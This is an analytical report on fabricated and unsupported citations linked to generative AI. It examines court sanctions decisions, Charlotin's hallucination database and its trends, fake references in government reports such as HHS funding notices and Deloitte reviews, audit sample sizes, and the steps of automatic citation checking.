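
No false reference is known to have followed this path all the way to a government document. Some have come close. Columbia Nursing reports that other papers already cite some of the fabricated references and that some appear in systematic reviews, which writers of clinical guidelines rely on. An official can catch a false reference by opening the cited study, or at least the journal issue that should contain it. Counting earlier citations won't catch it, because they may all have been copied from the same mistake.

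## What court decisions record

Most false references in published papers remain uncorrected. Court filings are read more critically, because the opposing party benefits from exposing a bad citation and the judge has to rule on the argument that depends on it. Judges who find a false citation often describe it in a written decision. These decisions are the main evidence of how false citations occur in real legal work.

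### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin wanted to know whether hallucinations were really a problem. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. By November 23, 2026, he had found 2,334 cases.

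Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds, or at least implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out mere allegations of hallucination. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions where nobody confirmed the alleged AI use, and calls this a judgment call.

Each entry is a decision, so one dispute can appear more than once. Many decisions resulted in a warning or no penalty, and some don't involve a citation. In one of the earliest, a Brazilian lawyer filed a fable co-written with ChatGPT in an election case, and the court fined the lawyer for litigating in bad faith.

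On October 12, 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 2,184 entries in the database's downloadable file. US courts accounted for 1,492 of them, or 68%. That share partly reflects the database's coverage, which Charlotin told Robert is particularly strong for the US because court information there is more accessible.

Two British counts show how much the number of cases found depends on the search. The barrister Matthew Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) listed 76 confirmed and suspected cases in early September 2026, and his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 eight weeks later. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 affected cases for 2026 so far, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Lee added 24 cases in eight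 weeks, almost as many as the Bureau found in eleven months. The counts could both be right, because Lee covers the whole UK, includes suspected cases and may have added older decisions.

Vaquill did not count types of error, but an early 2026 copy of the database shows them for its 50 newest entries, which Charlotin dated January 9 to 23.

| What the entry records | Entries (of 50) |
|---|---|
| At least one invented case | 47 |
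| A misrepresented case, law or document | 17 |
| A false quotation | 10 |
| Overturned case law | 2 |
| A named AI tool | 3 |

The categories overlap. Only three entries had no invented case, and in all three the court found false quotations. Two weeks is a small sample, but it suggests that at the start of 2026 judges were still writing mostly about invented cases.

### Who files them

Vaquill found 885 US entries for self-represented litigants and 587 for lawyers, a 60–40 split. In about 20 more, the party was identified as neither. Self-represented litigants usually do not subscribe to a legal database, and Liu and colleagues note that courts have found many of them unaware that AI can invent cases.

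The self-represented share has barely changed recently, although Liu and colleagues also say that it has risen steadily every year. A year before Vaquill's count, Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, downloaded the same file and found 160 US entries for self-represented litigants and 117 for lawyers and paralegals, a self-represented share of 58%. Lawyers' entries have grown almost as fast as those for self-represented litigants. Vaquill counted 4 lawyers' entries from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October 12.

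Pfefferkorn removed three entries that did not belong and read the court orders for the other 114. The cases involved 129 law firms and government offices. Half were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%.

Court decisions don't show that small firms are more careless. Small practices dominate the US legal profession, as Pfefferkorn says, and nobody knows what share of AI-assisted briefs they write. They do have fewer colleagues to check a draft and less money for research subscriptions. A large firm may also catch more of its errors before a judge sees them.

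The AI tool used is usually unknown. Of the 587 lawyer entries in Vaquill's count, 321 list the tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified". Only 117 name a tool. About 57 of those name ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 name Claude, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis. ChatGPT's lead is weak evidence of its quality, since it is the most widely used chatbot.

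Judges and prosecutors also appear in the file. Pfefferkorn found no US prosecutors in the data up to October 2025, but the January entries include a prosecutor from California. A false citation in a judge's order can do more harm than one in a brief, because later courts may rely on the order. Pfefferkorn warns courts not to repeat nonexistent cases cited by lawyers, which can happen even when the judge doesn't use AI.

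### *Mata v. Avianca* and the copies of cases that did not exist

The first widely known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023, though Charlotin's list has a few earlier ones, including the Brazilian fable. In *Mata*, a passenger had sued Avianca for a personal injury, and the airline asked the court to dismiss the claim. The passenger's lawyers had a limited research subscription and used ChatGPT to find cases for their reply. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist, such as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

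When Avianca and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations. A document can therefore confirm a citation only if it comes from a source other than the model that produced the citation.

Judge Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". He imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his explanation of why such citations cannot count as a legal argument: "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

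### Candor in *Fletcher v. Experian*

A Dallas lawyer's reply brief in *Fletcher v. Experian* contained 21 errors, according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (2026). She filed it with the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, in her firm's appeal of a penalty for a poorly researched complaint. The court decided the case in February 2026.

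Legal Newsline described the errors as "nonexistent court citations", but the Fifth Circuit (2026) described them more broadly, as quotations, citations and assertions that the underlying case law did not support. A reader of the news report would think that looking up the case names was enough to find every error.

The court asked the lawyer to explain the false citations. Legal Newsline reports that she first denied using AI, then said she had used it only to tidy her prose and that the citations came from "publicly available sources". The judges concluded that AI had drafted a substantial part, if not all, of the brief, and that she had not been forthcoming. They ordered her to pay $2,500 and said they would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility.

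Other courts reason the same way. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, a June 2026 decision that Vaquill describes, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. The court said a lesser penalty might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologized when they first corrected the brief.

Penalties are a poor guide to how bad the citations were, because one lawyer may receive a warning and another a suspension for the same false citation, depending on what they say afterwards. In Vaquill's count, the median amount among US lawyer entries with a dollar figure was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204. Some of these sums include the other side's legal fees.

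### A professional tool in *United States v. Farris*

In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer appointed by the court to handle a criminal appeal filed a main brief that misquoted case law and misrepresented what courts had held. Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs* explains that he had told a staff member to upload the court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's generative AI tool for legal work, and have it write a first draft. He had only recently started using CoCounsel and did not check the draft properly.

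EDRM's *"Hallucinations" by West's CoCounsel?* reports that the lawyer told the court he had never before used CoCounsel "in this way for a Court of Appeals brief", and that he had repeated the process for his reply brief. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) records that the court removed him from the case and denied him payment for the appeal. His client had to continue with a different lawyer or without one.

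The controlled tests found the same kind of errors in tools connected to a legal database. One case can't show how often CoCounsel makes them, but it does show that output from a respected supplier's tool still needs checking. The court itself warned that a tool can carry this risk even if it comes from a supplier that lawyers trust.

In *Gharavi v. Google*, a January 2026 case in California, a declaration cited a nonexistent Wisconsin criminal case that Bloomberg Law had reported. The court found that the mistake was inadvertent and came from relying on Bloomberg, and it refused to impose sanctions.

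### A prosecutor and a search engine

In November 2026, English newspapers reported that a senior prosecutor had cited an invented precedent to the High Court on behalf of the Crown Prosecution Service. Two senior judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian, as quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search.

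If so, the case shows how a person can pick up a false citation without deciding to use AI. Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the results. A rule against drafting with chatbots would not cover this, and a lawyer who truthfully says "I did not use AI to write this" may still have copied a citation from one of these answers.

An English defendant who represents himself is even less likely than an opposing lawyer to notice that a prosecutor has cited a precedent that does not exist.

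### Errors that a case-law search would miss

In September 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court fined a defense lawyer and held him in contempt over a murder appeal brief he had prepared with help from ChatGPT. Scarcella (2026) reports in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* that the brief contained made-up police testimony and witnesses who did not exist. Appeal briefs cite the trial record as well as earlier cases, and someone has to check the transcript to find out that a witness never testified, because no public database of court opinions would show it.

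A bad correction can also hide the error. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, decided in Delaware in November 2026, a lawyer had put invented quotations in a brief. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the false statements of law in place. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the Oregon case with the $110,204 figure, lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the propositions those cases had supposedly established. According to Vaquill, the court called this a coverup.

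Both edits made the brief harder to check. Software can detect when a quotation does not appear in an opinion, but if the quotation marks are removed, a reader has to judge whether the opinion supports the paraphrase. Removing the citation leaves the reader with no source to consult.

### When nobody can show where a citation came from

In *Mata* and *Farris*, the lawyers admitted using AI. Without an admission, a court usually has only the citation itself as evidence, and a made-up citation looks the same whether a person or an AI invented it.

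In *State v. Smith*, decided on December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). The lawyer agreed that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked enough, but she could not explain how they got there. She said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief.

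The court did not determine where the citations came from. It struck them and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel. It added that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

Her denial may be true, since she might have copied the citations from another lawyer's brief or a website whose author had used AI without her knowing. But the denial does not prove that she did not use AI, because the lawyer in *Fletcher* also denied using it at first. In March 2026, the same Nebraska court had dismissed an appeal over at least 20 fictitious or inaccurate citations. It found that the lawyer's explanations "lack credibility", according to Mealey's *Nebraska High Court Sanctions Lawyer* (2026).

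An AI incident tracker run by the company Axis Intelligence added *State v. Smith* within days. Its entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but listed generative AI as the system involved. Newsroom America points out that the tracker's own rules exclude judgments that don't establish where a false citation came from. The entry's citation is unsupported because the decision it links to is real but does not say that generative AI was involved.

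Charlotin's criteria are looser, because a court need only imply that a party relied on hallucinated material. He lists the tool as "Implied" in 44 of the 50 January entries. In one of his earliest entries, a 2023 appeal in Western Australia, the court said only that a self-represented man had perhaps had help from a program such as ChatGPT. Some entries may therefore involve false citations that a person invented or miscopied. Such entries are probably few, because invented cases were rare before language models, but nobody can identify them from the decisions.

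### Whether the number is falling

Robert reports Charlotin's counts for each quarter of 2026.

| Quarter of 2026 | Decisions | Decisions per day |
|---|---|---|
| First | 462 | 5.1 |
| Second | 435 | 4.8 |
| Third | 376 | 4.1 |
| Fourth, to about November 23 | 117 | 2.2 |

Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. He also doubts the problem was ever very big, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

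Liu and colleagues were more pessimistic in June 2026, writing that the number of filings with invented citations was growing steadily and that the trend would not correct itself. Judges they quote describe an "enormous waste of judicial resources", and some have raised penalties because lighter ones did not deter anyone.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the quarterly number can be well above last year's and still have fallen since the spring. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves about 940 decisions for all earlier years. Even if all of those came from 2025, that year would have averaged about 235 a quarter, far fewer than the third quarter of 2026. Liu and colleagues published before that quarter began, and their chart shows a running total, which can't go down. Their total also includes Charlotin's cases, so it does not independently confirm his.

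Chance explains some of the decline. If decisions arrive independently at a steady rate of about 450 a quarter, two quarters will typically differ by about 30. The drop of 27 from the first quarter to the second is no evidence of a trend. The drop of 86 from the first to the third is nearly three times the typical difference, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. Real decisions cluster somewhat, which makes large swings a little more common. For example, Pfefferkorn found that judges criticized one family-court lawyer in four cases within 30 days.

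#### Reporting lag

Charlotin often finds decisions weeks or months after courts issue them, so counts for the latest quarters always look too low. The database grew by 150 entries between October 10 and November 23, but only 117 entries date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new ones, or more than a fifth, were older decisions. The January copy listed 912 cases, at least 50 of them from January, which leaves no more than 862 from before 2026. By November, the database had about 940 cases from before 2026, so Charlotin had added roughly 80 of them since January.

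Comparing a fresh count with a later one gives an estimate of the lag. In the January copy, the newest 50 entries covered 15 days, or 3.3 a day. The first quarter eventually averaged 5.1 a day. If January was a typical month, a fresh count includes about two-thirds of the decisions. Correcting for this raises the fourth-quarter figure from 2.2 a day to about 3.4, which is still below the third quarter's 4.1. The correction is probably too large, because Charlotin has had longer to find the decisions from October.

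He has also been adding entries more slowly, at 3.4 a day since early October, down from about 5 a day between May and then. There may be fewer decisions to find, or he may have spent less time looking. The number of recorded decisions has probably fallen since early 2026, though by less than the latest figures suggest.

#### Changes in what courts notice

Fewer decisions do not necessarily mean fewer false citations. Judges may be tiring of the subject. A judge who struck a false citation in 2024 might have written two pages about it, but a judge in late 2026 may write only a sentence. Charlotin's criteria exclude passing references, so the later decision would not count. Lawyers may also withdraw a brief before the judge rules on it if the other side warns them about a false citation.

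Better detection, by contrast, raises the count. Charlotin has built a citation checker, PelAIkan, and run it on some filings in his database. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a January 2026 case in Kansas, the court warned a self-represented man without establishing whether his brief contained any hallucinations. PelAIkan found at least two, along with several misrepresentations. As more courts and opponents use such software, they should find errors they would once have missed, so a fall in the count despite this would be good news.

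A *Texas Lawyer* article that Robert links to suggested in November that subtler errors may be replacing invented citations. *Fletcher*, *Farris* and *Leiske* fit that description, but three cases can't establish a trend. Misrepresentation has also been part of the problem from the start. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists seven misrepresented cases alongside ten invented ones. Counting the error types in his file for each quarter could settle the question, but no such count has appeared.

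A shift from invented cases to misstated ones would fit the results of the controlled tests, and it would also produce the decline that Charlotin reports. If courts notice invented cases far more often than misstated ones, the count would fall even if the number of bad briefs stayed the same.

His explanation also holds only if the tools people actually use have improved. The experiment on ChatGPT's free default models found no steady improvement through late 2025. Models from 2026 may well do better, especially when they search before answering.

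Neither side's argument about the burden depends much on these counts. If the person filing a brief does not check its citations, opposing lawyers, the judge's clerks or the judge must do it. A nonexistent case can take longer to check than a real one because it is unclear when to stop searching. Liu and colleagues expect the work to grow even if error rates fall, since cheaper drafting will lead to more filings. Judges also have to check accurate briefs, which do not appear in Charlotin's database.

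### Why the records give no error rate

A false citation has to pass several stages before it enters the database. Someone must notice it, the court must write about it at enough length, the decision must be available, and Charlotin must find it. The number of recorded decisions, *R*, is therefore

$$
R = F \times q \times c
$$

where *F* is the number of AI-assisted filings, *q* is the share of them with at least one false citation, and *c* is the chance that such a filing ends up as an entry. Only *R* is known. If *c* is one in ten, the 1,390 decisions from 2026 represent about 14,000 bad filings. If it is one in a hundred, they represent about 139,000. Dividing either figure by *F* would give the error rate, but courts do not record which filings had help from AI, and many litigants don't say.

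The database is thus close to a minimum count. It omits filings that nobody caught, but its total can be slightly inflated because some disputes have more than one entry and a few entries may not involve AI at all, as *State v. Smith* shows.

The chance of detection also varies with the type of error. Suppose 1,000 briefs each cite an invented case and another 1,000 each cite a real case that does not support the argument. If courts catch and write about 30% of the first group and 2% of the second, the database will contain 300 entries with an invented case and 20 without. Invented cases would appear in 94% of entries, the same share as in January 2026, even though the two kinds of brief were equally common.

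Those detection rates are made up, and other combinations would fit the January figures just as well. Some of the imbalance is probably real, because many self-represented litigants use chatbots with no access to a legal database. But the controlled tests suggest unsupported citations are common too, so courts are probably missing many of them.

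## False citations in government and regulatory documents

A lawyer who cites a false case has an opponent with a reason to expose it, but a government report may have no such reader at publication, and its errors can stand until a journalist or academic happens to check the footnotes. In the best-documented case, the government did have opponents, because it tied money to a policy and the people who lost that money sued.

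### *Hennepin County v. HHS*

Since 2010, Congress has funded local programs to prevent teenage pregnancy, and it appropriated $101 million for 2026. Most of the money must go to Tier 1 grants, which fund the replication of programs "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". A smaller share goes to Tier 2 grants, which fund tests of new ideas.

On June 23, 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices inviting applications, one for each tier. Both notices required recipients to teach "body literacy", by which HHS meant knowing how a healthy body works. Three days later, HHS terminated nearly all the existing grants. Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington State and two nonprofits sued on July 14.

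#### The footnotes

The Tier 1 notice, HHS's *Replicating Effective Teen Pregnancy Prevention (TPP) Programs* (2026), offered about $63 million for an estimated 52 awards. HHS made its case for body literacy in about two pages, with six references in five footnotes. It said studies show that girls who receive this education are "much more likely to remain abstinent". For that claim, it cited a 2004 program evaluation and a 2012 review of fertility awareness methods, which couples use to avoid pregnancy by tracking fertile days.

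Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), looked up the seven articles that HHS cited across the two notices and could not find five of them as cited. Of those five, two appeared to be invented, and three had titles similar to those of real articles published in different journals.

The plaintiffs argued in their opening brief, Public Citizen's *Mem in Support of 705 stay* (2026), that the real articles would not have supported HHS's claims either. HHS cited one reference for the claim that body literacy leads adolescents to healthier decisions, but the closest real article analyzed sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. The real review of fertility awareness methods compared how well they work and did not support the claim about abstinence. Correcting the journal names in these fabricated citations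 would therefore not have been enough, because the likely sources did not support the claims.

A careful reader could have become suspicious from the notice alone. In a short description added to the reference, HHS described the 2012 review as showing that fertility awareness education increases knowledge and self-efficacy, which is not the same as abstinence. Another reference places an article on pages 1–8 of the third issue of the *American Journal of Public Health* for 2012. That journal numbers its pages continuously through the year, so a third issue would not normally start at page 1.

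HHS held the recipients to a higher standard. They had to submit all their teaching materials for a medical accuracy review before using them.

#### What the judge found about AI

Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the policy on August 19, eight weeks after HHS published the notices. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), he wrote that the notices cited studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support" the propositions in question, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

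The plaintiffs asked him to infer from the errors that HHS had used AI. He did not make that finding and said only that the errors were typical of AI. His opinion does not identify a tool or describe any evidence of how the notices were drafted. A person could have produced the same errors by copying references from a website or an advocacy paper without opening them, as the lawyer in *State v. Smith* may have done.

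His finding about the citations was also provisional. He used the word "appear" and cited Talmor's count with the signal "see also", which marks additional support. He warned that conclusions reached so quickly, without the agency's full record, might not last.

Talmor worked for one side, but HHS had a chance to answer her. HHS's *Defendants' Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argued that the department had "considered the available evidence", but that argument did not mention the citations. Five days later, Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply re Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) pointed out that HHS had not defended them. If the articles existed, HHS could easily have produced copies, so its silence makes Talmor's account more credible. The silence is not evidence that AI was involved, because an agency would have the same reason to keep quiet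 about an employee's mistake.

#### Whether the citations decided the case

The passage on citations takes up a few lines of a ten-page discussion. Cooper gave several other reasons for concluding that the policy was likely "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for agency action without adequate reasons:

- HHS told recipients to avoid "gender ideology" and content that "normalizes" teenage sex, but did not define these terms.
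- It required abstinence education of everyone, although the evidence before the court indicated that teaching abstinence alone does not work.
- It required body literacy in Tier 1, which Congress reserved for proven programs, while acknowledging a near absence of standards for teaching it.
- It cut the grants from five years to two and dropped its own system for reviewing evidence without acknowledging the change.

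The judge would very probably have ruled the same way if every footnote had been accurate. But the citations were decisive for the notice's claim that body literacy keeps girls abstinent, because HHS gave no other evidence for it.

Real studies found later would probably not have saved the policy. At the hearing, the government's lawyer tried to soften some of the requirements, but Cooper refused to consider the changes because they came from "counsel, not the agency". The Supreme Court had applied the same rule in *State Farm*.

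#### What happened next

*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from implementing the policy until the judge makes a final ruling. The judge did not restore the terminated grants because it was unclear whether his court or the Court of Federal Claims had the power to do so.

Two headlines overstated the ruling. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* describes an order that the court never gave, and HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) is misleading because the existing grants remained canceled. Crosscheck, which advertises "cited, verified" journalism, credited a quotation about the two tiers to the D.C. Circuit, but Cooper had taken it from a Ninth Circuit decision.

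On September 2, the plaintiffs filed a motion to "hold funds", and both sides had filed their arguments on it by September 16 (Georgetown Law, 2026). HHS had planned to award the new grants on September 30, the last day of the federal fiscal year, so the plaintiffs presumably wanted to keep the money from being spent or expiring. Georgetown Law's record of the lawsuit ends on September 16 and shows no appeal.

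In a later lawsuit over family planning grants, HHS's lawyers argued in *Defendants' Combined Reply re Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the Hennepin decision depended on the canceled grants and on the strict eligibility rules in the notices. They did not mention the citations there.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

HHS had faced similar accusations a year earlier. On May 22, 2025, a presidential commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published a report on children's health, known as the MAHA report. A week later, the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the report's sources did not appear to exist. One was a paper on adolescent mental health attributed to Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, who told NOTUS that she had not written it.

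The *Washington Post* then examined the references. According to HealthDay's summary of its findings, the first version had 522 scientific footnotes, at least 21 of which had dead links, and several of the cited studies did not exist. A dead link does not necessarily mean that a reference was fabricated. The *Post* also found that some web addresses contained a tag that ChatGPT adds to its references. This is stronger evidence of AI use than anything in the Hennepin opinion, because a person typing a reference would have no reason to include the tag. It shows that someone used ChatGPT to find or format those references, but not that ChatGPT wrote the report.

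The White House blamed "formatting issues" and posted a corrected version on the day NOTUS published its story. HHS said the substance was unchanged. Replacing an invented study with a real one in a few hours leaves little time to reconsider the sentence that cites it, though HHS may be right about the report as a whole, which has hundreds of other references.

Seven invented sources among 522 footnotes is about 1.3%, well below GPT-5.1's rate of false case citations in legal drafts. The true figure could be higher, since the reporters were looking for examples and did not claim to have found them all.

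According to Techdirt, a report that HHS Secretary Kennedy sent to Congress in June 2025 to support changes to COVID vaccine recommendations cited several unpublished studies. These studies may well be real, and citing them does not suggest AI use, but readers cannot easily check them.

### Deloitte's report for Australia

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of the computer system it uses to penalize welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for the review. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book she had not written. He then found about 20 errors, including citations of nonexistent academic works and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment on automated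 welfare debts. The *Australian Financial Review* reported the errors in August.

The department posted a corrected version in early October. Deloitte removed the quotation and 14 of the original 141 references, and disclosed that it had used GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service. It also agreed to repay the last installment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

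Rudge noticed that Deloitte had replaced some invented references with several real ones each. He took this to mean that the original statements had not been based on any particular source. If he is right, the new citations may support the text, but they do not show where it came from. The same problem arises when a model answers from memory and then looks for a citation.

The invented quotation was arguably worse than the missing books. The review was partly about whether the penalty system followed the law, so a false account of what a judge had said could have misled officials about their legal duties.

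### Two reports in Newfoundland and Labrador

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had two cases within three months. The first was the *Education Accord*, a 10-year plan for its schools and universities, which the government released in late August 2025. Two weeks later, CBC News reported that at least 15 of its sources did not appear to exist. One was a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*, supposedly from the National Film Board of Canada. The board had no such film, but the same reference appears in a University of Victoria style guide as a made-up example of how to cite a film.

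That example suggests how the error arose. A model could have learned the reference from the guide and reproduced it as if it were real. But a person in a hurry could also have copied it, and nobody has established that AI was used to write the *Accord*.

The second case was a staffing plan for the province's health system. Deloitte received nearly C$1.6 million for the plan, which the government released in May 2025. In November, *The Independent*, a local news site, reported that the plan contained at least four false citations. One citation named real researchers as co-authors of a paper that did not exist, and one of the researchers said she had never worked with some of the others.

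Deloitte Canada said it had used AI "selectively" to support a small number of citations, but not to write the report. It promised to correct the citations and stood by its recommendations. Its explanation implies that someone followed the method described earlier, writing the statements first and then using AI to find sources for them. Apparently no one checked that the sources were real.

### South Africa, Alaska and other cases

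*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026), a survey for the news site Rest of World, describes five cases in which AI errors embarrassed governments. The consequence for the document itself was most severe in South Africa, where the government published a draft national AI policy for public comment in April 2026. News24 then reported that at least six of the draft's 67 academic references did not exist. Later that month, Communications Minister Solly Malatsi withdrew the whole draft and said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them.

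In 2024, Alaska's education commissioner, Deena Bishop, used generative AI to help draft a resolution on restricting cell phones in schools, and the draft cited studies that did not exist. Bishop said she had noticed the problem and sent corrected references to the state board of education before it voted, but the *Alaska Beacon* found that some false references were still in the version the board adopted.

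This is the only one of these cases in which an official is known to have caught part of the problem first. The corrections still failed because nobody made sure that the board used the corrected text.

### The cases compared

| Document | Type of error | Who exposed it | Time from release | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska resolution on school phones (2024) | nonexistent studies | journalists, after a partial correction by the commissioner | about 4 months | board had already adopted it |
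| MAHA report (2025) | nonexistent studies, dead links | journalists | 1 week | corrected the same day |
| Deloitte, Australia (2025) | nonexistent works, invented quotation | an academic | under 2 months | corrected, part of the fee repaid |
| *Education Accord* (2025) | at least 15 apparently nonexistent sources | journalists | 2 weeks | government acknowledged possible errors |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador (2025) | at least 4 false citations | journalists | 6 months | Deloitte promised corrections |
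| South African AI policy (2026) | at least 6 nonexistent articles | journalists | about 2 weeks | draft withdrawn |
| HHS funding notices (2026) | 5 of 7 articles not found as cited | opposing party | 3 weeks | policy blocked, largely on other grounds |

Outsiders exposed the errors in all seven documents after publication, so whatever checks the documents went through were inadequate. Some of the errors took little expertise to find. Keyes knew which papers she had written, and anyone could have searched for the missing articles by title. Governments may catch other false citations before publication, because the public rarely hears about an error that an official removes from a draft.

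The consequences are not proportional to the number of errors. South Africa withdrew an entire draft AI policy over at least six false references, while the MAHA report kept its conclusions after at least seven were replaced. A draft is easier to withdraw than a finished report, and a government proposing AI rules has a special reason to be embarrassed by such mistakes.

The evidence that AI was responsible also varies. Bishop and both Deloitte firms admitted using it, and Malatsi thought AI was the most likely explanation. The evidence for the MAHA report is the ChatGPT tag, while for the *Accord* and the HHS notices it is only the nature of the errors. Describing all seven as "AI hallucinations" therefore overstates the evidence, as the incident tracker did with *State v. Smith*.

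### Where governments use language models to draft

Officials in several countries use or plan to use language models for work close to rulemaking. The most direct evidence is a January 2026 ProPublica report that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini write draft regulations and had already used it on an unpublished aviation rule. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that they did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said. He expected a first draft to take about 20 minutes.

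At a demonstration for staff, a presenter suggested that employees would proofread the results. Proofreading for style would miss unsupported citations, and properly checking 40 references takes far longer than 20 minutes. ProPublica described only a plan and one unpublished draft, so its report is not evidence that a published transportation rule contains a false citation.

Other uses come at different stages of lawmaking:

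- In Porto Alegre, Brazil, the city council unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters in 2023 before learning that ChatGPT had written it.
- The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help draft new laws and suggest amendments to existing ones.
- In the UK, the government has built a tool called Consult that sorts responses to public consultations by theme. The Scottish government was the first to use it.
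- The *Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that staff at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had used an AI tool to review more than 1,000 sections of regulations and identify ones the law did not require.

An employee at the housing department told the *Post* that the tool had misread the law in several places and treated correct wording as wrong. An error like that could lead to a valid rule being removed without producing any false citations.

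This list is certainly incomplete. Most governments do not label documents written with AI, and an official can use a chatbot without telling anyone. In five of the seven cases above, the public learned of confirmed or likely AI use only because someone found the errors.

### Why there is no error rate

The seven cases show that false citations can get into official documents, but not how often they do. Calculating a rate requires a count of all the documents examined, including those with no errors. No published audit appears to have drawn a random sample of government documents and checked their citations. The audits of fabricated references described earlier covered scientific papers. The closest study of citation support examined mental health policy documents, but it measured how accurately people quoted real sources.

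The known cases are also far from typical. Journalists are more likely to check a disputed health report than a technical notice about drainage, and opponents had money at stake in the HHS case. Most of the known errors are citations to sources that do not exist, which are the easiest to spot. The HHS case is the only one in which the people who found the errors publicly compared several of the likely real sources with the claims, and they found unsupported citations too. If reporters had done the same with the other documents, they might well have found more.

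None of the seven is a final regulation. The HHS notices come closest, because recipients had to follow them to receive money. Final rules in the US usually go through public comment first, which gives outsiders a chance to find bad citations. They also tend to be longer and more technical, so it is hard to guess whether they contain more errors or fewer.

A useful audit would not have to be enormous. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, researchers need a random sample of about

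$$
n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}
$$

documents. If about 2% of documents contain a fabricated citation and the researchers want to be within one percentage point, they need about 750. A smaller sample would still set a limit. If they checked 100 documents and found no fabricated citations, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 3%.

Checking whether the sources support the text would take much longer than checking that they exist, because someone has to read them. Researchers could keep the work manageable by selecting a few citations at random from each document. They should also include documents from before 2022, since only a comparison would show how much AI has added to the problem of unsupported citations.

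## How well software detects bad citations

Software could help researchers audit far more government documents and help judges' clerks check briefs much faster. A checker is a program that scans a finished document and flags citations that appear false or unsupported. Several companies already sell checkers to lawyers. In published tests, the better checkers catch nearly all invented cases but do worse on subtler errors, and many of the citations they flag are sound.

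### The steps of an automatic check

A program has to do five things to check the sentence that quotes *State Farm* on the "rational connection" between the facts and an agency's choice.

1. Extract the citation and its claim. The program picks out the case name, the number 463 U.S. 29, the page, the quoted words and the proposition. Simple pattern rules can find the numbers because their format is so regular. Working out which words the citation covers usually takes a language model.
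2. Look up the number. This needs a database of published decisions.
3. Compare the name in the document with the name in the database. The program must recognize that "Mfrs. Ass'n" stands for "Manufacturers Association".
4. Find the quotation. This needs the full text of the opinion. Confirming the pincite also needs a copy that marks where each printed page begins.
5. Judge whether the opinion supports the claim. This needs the full text and a reader, either a person or a language model.

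Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* points out that a database lookup is enough to find nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but finding the other errors requires the text of the opinion.

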